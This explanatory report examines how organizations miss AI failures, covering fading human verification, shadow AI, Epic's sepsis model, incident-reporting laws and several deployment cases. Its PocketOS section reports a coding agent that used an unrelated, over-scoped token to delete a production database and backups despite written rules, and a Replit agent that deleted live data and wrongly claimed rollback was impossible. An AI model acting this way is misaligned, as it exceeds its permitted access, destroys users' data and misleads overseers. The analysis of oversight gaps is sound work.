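People describe trust in AI as a reason to check it less. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several did not notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One began verifying answers again after finding that an AI system had cited an article that did not exist.

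That renewed attention may fade quickly. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The evidence is weak, because only six people were in the second group and, across the whole experiment, a visible failure did not improve detection afterward.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarizes the older experiment with radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Because every radiologist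 saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of bad advice.

Similar habits appear in real use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's data on Claude Code, in which new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave it more freedom. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers who made that second assumption would miss every hidden defect in the programming experiment.

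Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three programming tasks. They then saw how their solutions had actually performed, and in the next round they fixed 51%. Practice may account for some of the gain, but feedback is a plausible cause, and stalled pilots usually lack it. The insurer's handlers might check more carefully if someone showed them each month which of the payments they approved had turned out to be wrong.

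None of these experiments followed the same people for months, so the claim that checking declines over a year-long pilot is an extrapolation. A manager can't measure any decline by watching how busy people are. In the programming experiment, typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the people who caught a defect from those who missed it. Those who caught one took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

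### Use that the organization can't see

So far the organization has chosen the readers. Shadow AI, the use of AI tools without approval, has no such readers, and a stalled project can encourage it. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian organizations that run communications, energy or water services. All but one organization reported unapproved use, despite the strict security rules that govern these services. The exception had blocked public AI tools early. One interviewee put the share of staff involved at "close to 80 or 90%".

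Staff mostly used chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations and help with code. No interviewee knew of anyone secretly running an AI agent. Most failures are therefore likely to involve unreliable behavior, such as inventing a regulation in a report, rather than the unauthorized actions that software developers and evaluators have recorded.

Several interviewees connected the use of outside AI tools to their employers' slow decisions. One said that an organization with five-year planning cycles is "not nimble enough to take advantage of an emerging technology". Another said that under four-year regulatory cycles, a company that fails to anticipate an investment may miss its chance to make it. Approved tools cost money that nobody had budgeted, while public chatbots were free or cheap and already on employees' phones. Some organizations tolerated the outside tools until they could pay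 for their own.

A stall can therefore move AI use out of sight without reducing it much. Suppose one in five of the 1,950 handlers outside the insurer's pilot pasted one claim a day into a private chatbot. They would process 85,800 claims a year, more than a third as many as the official pilot, with no log and nobody assigned to look for errors.

Ending the stall would not make all of this use visible. In several organizations, staff used ChatGPT before any policy existed and kept using it after an approved tool arrived, particularly if the approved tool did less. Interviewees warned that a ban moves use to personal devices, where, as one said, "we can't see it at all". Many organizations preferred to allow public tools and monitor them.

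That monitoring software looks for leaks by flagging sensitive files as they leave the company. At one organization, it raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Interviewees described employees uploading engineering drawings, spreadsheets and drafts of regulatory documents. Such software can't detect whether the chatbot's answer was wrong or whether the employee relied on it, so an organization could have excellent records of what its staff sent to a chatbot without recording any of the chatbot's errors.

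Approved software can also hide AI use. Suppliers switched on AI features during routine updates, sometimes announcing them in small print, and one interviewee complained that suppliers "change the model whenever they want". The organization may then be running an untested system under a product name it approved years ago.

The interviewees reported no serious harm, and some gave that as a reason to tolerate the practice. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues consider this a risk, because each month without an incident makes unrecorded use seem more normal. Their evidence comes from senior managers, who can describe policy well but see little of what individual employees do. A sample of 27 organizations also can't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

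Surveys of workers give a better idea of how much they conceal. The Slack survey measured discomfort about telling a manager, but for a larger study published in 2025, KPMG and the University of Melbourne asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries what they had done. Of the employees, 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

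A fault in an AI tool can also go unnoticed when its use is widespread, approved and well recorded, as happened with Epic's sepsis tool. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The tool scored each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerted staff when the score was high. The first prominent outside test appeared in June 2021.

In that test, reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, University of Michigan researchers compared the tool's scores with what later happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalizations. The hospitalizations took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). About 7% of them involved sepsis.

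The researchers summarized the accuracy of Epic's sepsis tool as the area under the curve, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two emergency departments in Houston, found that at the usual alert setting the tool caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 hospitalizations, roughly 70 patients would have sepsis. The tool would flag 23 of them, miss 47, and raise about 170 false alarms.

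Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the tool could get credit for cases doctors had already recognized. The researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

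Any large hospital could have learned in a few weeks that the tool missed most sepsis cases, if someone had compared its scores with patients' records. The Michigan hospitalizations came to about 120 a day, and 7% involved sepsis, so roughly 100 cases accumulated every 12 days. A sample of 100 cases is enough to estimate the share the tool caught to within about nine percentage points.

Daily use did not prompt that comparison because the tool gives no alert when it misses a case. The doctor eventually diagnoses sepsis in the ordinary way, and nothing on the screen shows that the tool should have given a warning hours earlier. A nurse who dismisses several false alarms a day learns that the tool is annoying but not that it misses two-thirds of cases. Wide use can therefore fail to reveal a harm that it would reveal under the assumptions of Gans's model.

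Later tests showed that the tool's performance depended heavily on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original tool with results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A good experience at one hospital was therefore poor evidence that the tool would work well at another.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which used a different statistical method and could be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Wong had also led the 2021 study. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, higher than the original version's at every site.

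The new version still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to reach 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbor's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. The tool also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The study excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients this affected. If they count as missed, the tool caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there, not 60%.

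The test of the new version appeared four years after its release. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were already using that version. More than 100 health care organizations still used the original four years after the Michigan study, so publishing a fault evidently does not ensure that everyone stops using the system. TechTarget describes a review that found 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools between January 2018 and August 2025, covering 34 sites.

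### Who hears about a failure

The Michigan researchers published their findings in a medical journal. Insurers have no similar habit of publishing the faults they find in claims assistants, so outsiders would have to learn of them from an incident database or a legal report.

Incident databases depend heavily on the press. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI and uses AI to sort them into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Its entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* covers the study in which Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 698 incidents from posts on X. The monitor counts all 698 as one incident, supported by 15 articles from two days in March 2026. It classified 14 of the articles as reporting an incident and one as reporting only a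 hazard, although all 15 described the same study.

A count built this way measures news events. A widely covered study adds one entry, as does a deleted mailbox that makes the news, but a fault that 50 handlers quietly correct adds none.

Legal reporting duties apply whether or not journalists notice a failure, but they start at a much higher level of harm. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that built it, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two in the most disruptive cases. A business that uses the system has to inform the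 provider of serious incidents.

In 2026 the EU postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement appears not to cover the duty to report, which is in a different chapter of the Act, so that duty has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed. Until they apply, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet.

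Under the Act, a company that tests a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it has to report serious incidents during the test. This could cover a pilot at a hospital or an employer. It probably wouldn't cover the insurer's assistant, because the Act's list for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, not household claims.

Under a separate duty, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. The insurer's supplier might build its assistant on such a model, but the model's developer would have to report the fault only if it heard about it from the supplier and the fault caused serious harm.

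California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and also applies to developers of the most capable models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or inform an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can also submit reports. The law is better suited to the failures that AI companies' staff describe than to a skipped document.

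Suppose the insurer's handlers notice the skipped documents, the claims director loses interest, and the company drops the pilot without an announcement. Each channel would treat the failure differently:

| Channel | What has to happen first | Would it record this failure? |
|---|---|---|
| News-based incident databases | Someone makes the failure public | Almost certainly not |
| EU duty for high-risk systems | Serious harm from a system on the Act's list | Probably not |
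| EU duty for the most capable models | Serious harm that the model's developer hears about | Very unlikely |
| California's law | Injury, or a sign of catastrophic risk | No |

The answer would change if the assistant had contributed to someone's death and the provider knew it. But both laws depend on somebody linking the death to the assistant. A company can't report a death that it attributes to other causes, and for three years hospitals could have attributed the sepsis tool's misses to the difficulty of the disease.

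None of these channels would combine the faults that a few of the 100 law firms notice in their separate trials. The supplier is better placed to do so because it deals with every customer and can compare their complaints. Customers that have stopped using a product have little reason to complain again, so the supplier might have to ask them which errors their staff found. Neither law requires the supplier to ask when nobody has been seriously hurt.

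## What happens when stalled organizations scale up

Suppose the insurer's claims director finally approves the assistant for all 2,000 handlers. In the first week, they would settle 200,000 claims with it, almost as many as in the year-long pilot. The pilot could have prepared the company well, if handlers kept notes on skipped documents and somebody read them. It could also have left managers with a vague sense that the assistant works and a wish to make up for lost time by using a newer model and fewer checks.

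Surveys of AI adoption don't follow stalled organizations through a later expansion, so there is only indirect evidence about which outcome is more common. It comes from companies that changed models, surveys about human review, and a few expansions that went wrong in public.

### A new model in an old application

After a year's delay, the insurer would probably expand a different system from the one it tried. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year while keeping the software around it. Among those companies, 55% found that the new model did at least as well as the old one. The other 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old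 model. For 70%, the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering.

Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that executives often wrongly expect a newer model to give better results. Engineers tailor instructions and tools to one model, and the next may respond to them differently. If the insurer's engineers had found wording that made last year's model list every document in a claim, they would have to check that it still worked with the new one.

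A stronger model may also be less dependable than its test scores suggest. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* measures how consistently agents perform when they repeat a task. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy climbed steadily but reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on open-ended tasks. An agent that succeeds in 80% of attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 51% chance of succeeding all three times. An agent that succeeds in a demonstration to the board may therefore still be too unreliable for the claims department, which needs the right result every time.

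### Fewer human checks

Many leaders expect people to check less as AI spreads through their companies. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of the agents they use to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Only 16% of respondents to Deloitte's survey said they were prepared for the change, according to Lazzaro's Fortune article *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (2026).

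In the summer of 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat asked whether organizations let AI agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests, without human review, or were working toward this. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share doing either fell sharply between July and August.

| Survey | Respondents | Allow such changes or are working toward it |
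|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 157 | About two-thirds |
| July 2026 | 108 | 75% |
| August 2026 | 140 | 56% |

In August, 32% of organizations with autonomous agents let them make changes without human review for specific low-risk uses, and another 24% were working toward allowing this within a year. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. The July and August percentages exclude organizations without autonomous agents, but the June figure may include them. The June sample size comes from VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, and the July one comes from the consultancy Renascence.

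Chance alone would not usually produce a 19-point fall. Excluding the 16% of August respondents without agents leaves about 118 people. If the same share had no agents in July, that month's figure was about 91. With random samples of those sizes, the true fall would probably be between 6 and 32 points.

But the samples were not random, and VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of volunteers from its readers and panel each time. In August, 53% of them made the final decision on AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. Plumb points out that the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, and sees this as a sign of a real shift. However, the July survey included only about 48 of them.

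Other answers changed too quickly to be believable. The share using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in one month. The share reporting that an AI system had passed internal tests and then failed a customer rose from 49% to 61%. The August question covered a whole year, so the periods covered by the two surveys should have mostly overlapped. The August figure includes only organizations that test before release, which may explain part of the rise. The rest of the rise suggests that the two groups differed in more than their job titles.

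A one-month change in such a panel is therefore weak evidence that companies became more cautious. The three surveys together are better evidence that most of these organizations allow some unreviewed changes or are working toward allowing them. Many of the other answers describe plans, which a company can change more easily than its practice.

A bad experience does not seem to be enough to make a company keep its human reviewers. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports in its July results that organizations misled by a test were the most likely to remove people from the process. Companies that use agents heavily would run into more failures and also have more reason to automate approvals, so the failures may not have made anyone reckless. Still, the insurer might not scale up more carefully even if a handler discovered a skipped document.

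When people stop checking, the protection lost depends on the automated test that replaces them. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer service episodes for an airline and a retailer and recorded every change that agents made to the database. In 11 episodes, an agent made a change that the rules forbade. A language model acting as judge approved 10 or all 11 of these, depending on what it was given to read, and a stronger judge approved six. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did.

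The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it repeated an assessment, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. A manager could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. Eleven cases is a small sample, and in live use somebody first has to define which changes are acceptable. Still, the insurer could easily write one useful rule that bars the assistant from proposing a payment until the log shows that it opened every document in the claim.

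### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

The next four cases show what can go wrong when an organization gives AI more access or more work. None is a confirmed example of a company coming out of a long stall, so they are better evidence about how people discover failures than about the effects of stalling.

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes no gradual rollout in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of its systems for testing. The project's settings included written safety rules.

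The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. In nine seconds, one command deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

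Crane noticed almost immediately and contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. The newest backup that PocketOS could use was three months old. Customers arrived on Saturday to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane does not give a total cost.

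Railway confirmed the main facts in its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which states that an AI agent found the token and deleted the volume, and that Railway later recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced the recovery on April 27. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

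The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens already existed but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice clear.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its rules. A model can write a plausible explanation without access to what caused its action, so this explanation is weak evidence of the cause. The command is much better evidence. The agent apparently misunderstood what the volume contained, and it ignored an instruction not to run destructive commands unless asked, so its behavior was partly unreliable and partly misaligned.

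Railway changed its systems within days. Its website already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, and the company extended this to deletions requested by software. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make tokens' access levels clearer.

The danger was already public by July 2025, when an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted data from a live database. The agent said a rollback wouldn't work, but its user, Lemkin, recovered the data by hand. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and improving its recovery tools. Those fixes covered only Replit's customers, so they could not protect Railway's nine months later.

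### A lost season of Swedish television

In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the whole second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show on the Swedish channel TV4 (unrelated to Norway's TV 2). Aftonbladet's sources alleged that the production company, Mastiff, had let an agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the final edited version (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Neither this account nor TV4's covers how long or how widely Mastiff had been using AI agents.

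The loss is confirmed, but the agent's role in it is not. TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a human factor and said the big problem was that the backup had not worked. Landymore objected that her first comments did not rule out all AI involvement, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the claim disputed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) then reported that TV4's own investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. That investigation is the best available evidence, though TV4 has some interest in its production partner's reputation.

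It isn't clear from the public accounts who discovered the deletion or how quickly. The show's host, Ahmed Behran, heard about it from Aftonbladet. The raw footage survived, but editors had to recut the season, and TV4 postponed the premiere from November 22 to 2027. The reports don't mention either company announcing a change to its procedures.

A database built from news stories could easily have recorded this as a destructive AI failure on October 14 and never corrected the entry. That error matters less for prevention, because a working backup would have saved the season whether a person or an agent deleted it.

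### Commonwealth Bank: job cuts reversed in weeks

In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot that sorts incoming customer calls. In late July, the bank announced plans to cut 45 customer service jobs because of the bot. These were among 90 job cuts at the bank, according to the Cootamundra Herald. It's unclear from the sources how long the bank had tested the bot, but it planned the cuts before it had reliable information about how much work remained.

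According to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while staff said their workload was rising. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that calls had increased and managers were arranging overtime.

Even if the bank's figure was right, the reduction in calls could not by itself have justified cutting all 45 jobs. If each person worked 38 hours a week, 2,000 calls would fill their time only if every call took about 51 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts.

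Call center staff noticed the problem, and the Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union also asked members to report whether their workloads had increased, which gave staff a way to raise the problem outside the bank's management. On August 21, about three weeks after the announcement, the bank reversed the decision.

CBA told Information Age that it had been wrong to judge the jobs no longer needed, because its assessment had not considered everything relevant to the business. It did not say that the bot had given customers wrong answers. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, adds that the bank conceded that workloads had increased.

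The bank published no estimate of the error's cost. It apologized to the 45 employees. Crozier (2025) reports in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bank let them stay, move to another role or leave voluntarily. The Market Online reports that the bank also began reviewing its internal processes.

### Klarna: a slow decline in service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, expanded much faster. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to profits that year. It also said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents.

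In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began a small trial of hiring remote customer service workers so that customers could always reach a person. It kept its AI assistant, which still handled most chats. Klarna has not publicly said how much the lower quality cost or who first noticed it.

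About 15 months passed between the announcement and the admission. Managers may have known about the problem earlier, so it stayed hidden for at most 15 months after the announcement. Such a decline can easily go unnoticed in overall satisfaction scores. If 90% of customers have simple questions and their average score rises from 80 to 82, while the average for the 10% with difficult problems falls from 80 to 62, the overall average stays at 80.

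### Sudden and gradual failures

The clearest difference between the cases is how long it took for the problem to come to light.

| Case | Time until someone noticed | Recovery or reversal | Is the role of AI confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Minutes | About three days | Yes, by the hosting company |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | Not reported | Months, with the premiere moved to 2027 | No, TV4 found human error |
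| Commonwealth Bank | At most a few weeks after the cuts | About three weeks | Yes, but the bank blamed its staffing assessment |
| Klarna | Up to about 15 months | Began hiring people in May 2025 | Yes, the chief executive said quality had suffered |

A deletion is easy to notice when people need the data the same day. The car rental firms could not work without their reservations. If the agent had deleted an archive that nobody opened, PocketOS might have learned of it months later.

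Each deletion also exposed an older fault that nobody had noticed. PocketOS's backups were in the same place as its data, and the backup of the Swedish show didn't work. Neither fault caused trouble until someone needed the backup. Staff could have found both by trying to restore a copy as a test.

Declining service harms customers a little at a time, while a manager sees shorter calls and lower costs. In *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals in one survey used agents to diagnose outages, but 56% could not measure the quality of their agents' output.

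Organizations that scale up usually handle enough cases to reveal a drop in quality. Suppose human agents solve 80% of customers' problems and an assistant solves 76%. Checking 2,000 conversations of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. In its first month, Klarna's assistant handled 2,000 conversations in less than an hour. The insurer could likewise detect a decline in the quality of its summaries within days, if somebody measured it.

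These four cases became public because a customer, a newspaper, a union or a chief executive spoke about them. A gradual decline that nobody noticed could not be among them, so 15 months is not a reliable upper limit for failures of this kind.

### What a longer pilot would have caught

A longer pilot would probably not have protected PocketOS. The deletion required a credential problem, a powerful token within reach and an agent that used it. If those came together once in 10,000 tasks, a firm that gave its agents 20 tasks a day would need about four years to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. A pilot with the same access could also have destroyed the same database, so the firm might have had no warning before the loss. Someone reviewing which files and tokens the agent could reach would have found the danger in an afternoon.

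If TV4 is right, a longer trial of AI would not have saved the season. If Aftonbladet's sources are right, a trial on copied files might have revealed the danger without harming the show, but only if the agent happened to delete something during the trial.

Commonwealth Bank is the best case for waiting before deciding whether to cut jobs. Staff reported higher workloads within weeks, so comparing calls, overtime and waiting times for another month or two would probably have been enough to judge the bot's effect. The bank could have used the bot throughout that time.

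Klarna needed a better comparison. More time alone would probably not have helped, since the assistant had already handled millions of conversations. Klarna could have sent a random tenth of chats to human agents and measured how many problems were actually solved in each group, counting the difficult cases separately. If the insurer's pilot included a comparison like this, the insurer would be far better prepared after three months than after a year without one.

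Limits on access do more against sudden failures. A token that could change only web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and a 48-hour delay on deletions would have let Crane undo it within minutes. A daily backup stored elsewhere would have reduced the loss from three months of records to at most a day's. The written rules did not stop the agent, so Crane argues that the systems an agent uses must enforce the limits.

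Crane also wants a person to confirm every destructive action, but a delay probably protects better because it still works after someone has approved the wrong command without reading it, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

Backups can't restore customer service that has been getting worse for a year, but an organization that keeps enough experienced people can return to its old way of working. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision in weeks partly because it still had the 45 employees, while Klarna had to recruit. The insurer still has its experienced people because it stalled, but it would lose this protection if it cut jobs in the same month that it scaled up.

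### Fewer and narrower agents

Some of the most enthusiastic adopters now use fewer agents. Lazzaro interviewed executives at four companies that a Fortune survey ranked highly for their use of agents. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, had cut the number in its own operations from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees that work. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents and then decided to focus on how its business processes worked.

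The mining company Freeport-McMoRan started more narrowly. It looked for work that was frequent, done largely by hand and suited to agents, and is now introducing agents in around ten areas. In six months, they processed about $500 million in invoices for one product line, and the company plans to use them for others. Each process has its own performance targets. Adobe similarly measures both whether an agent achieved the intended result and how much time it saved.

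Lazzaro presents these changes as lessons in earning a return, and the companies did not say they made them for safety. Two of the four companies also sell agents, and a list of successful adopters leaves out those that gave up. But a narrow deployment is easier to check. Freeport-McMoRan can compare an agent's invoice with the weight and contents of the shipment, while a company with hundreds of loosely defined agents may not know what a correct result would be for many of them.

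A company can change its strategy and still not know where its agents are. Salesforce's White and Kyndryl's chief information officer, Kim Basile, both said they didn't know how many workflows now involved agents. If a supplier announced a fault in a model, companies in that position might first have to find out which of their departments used it.
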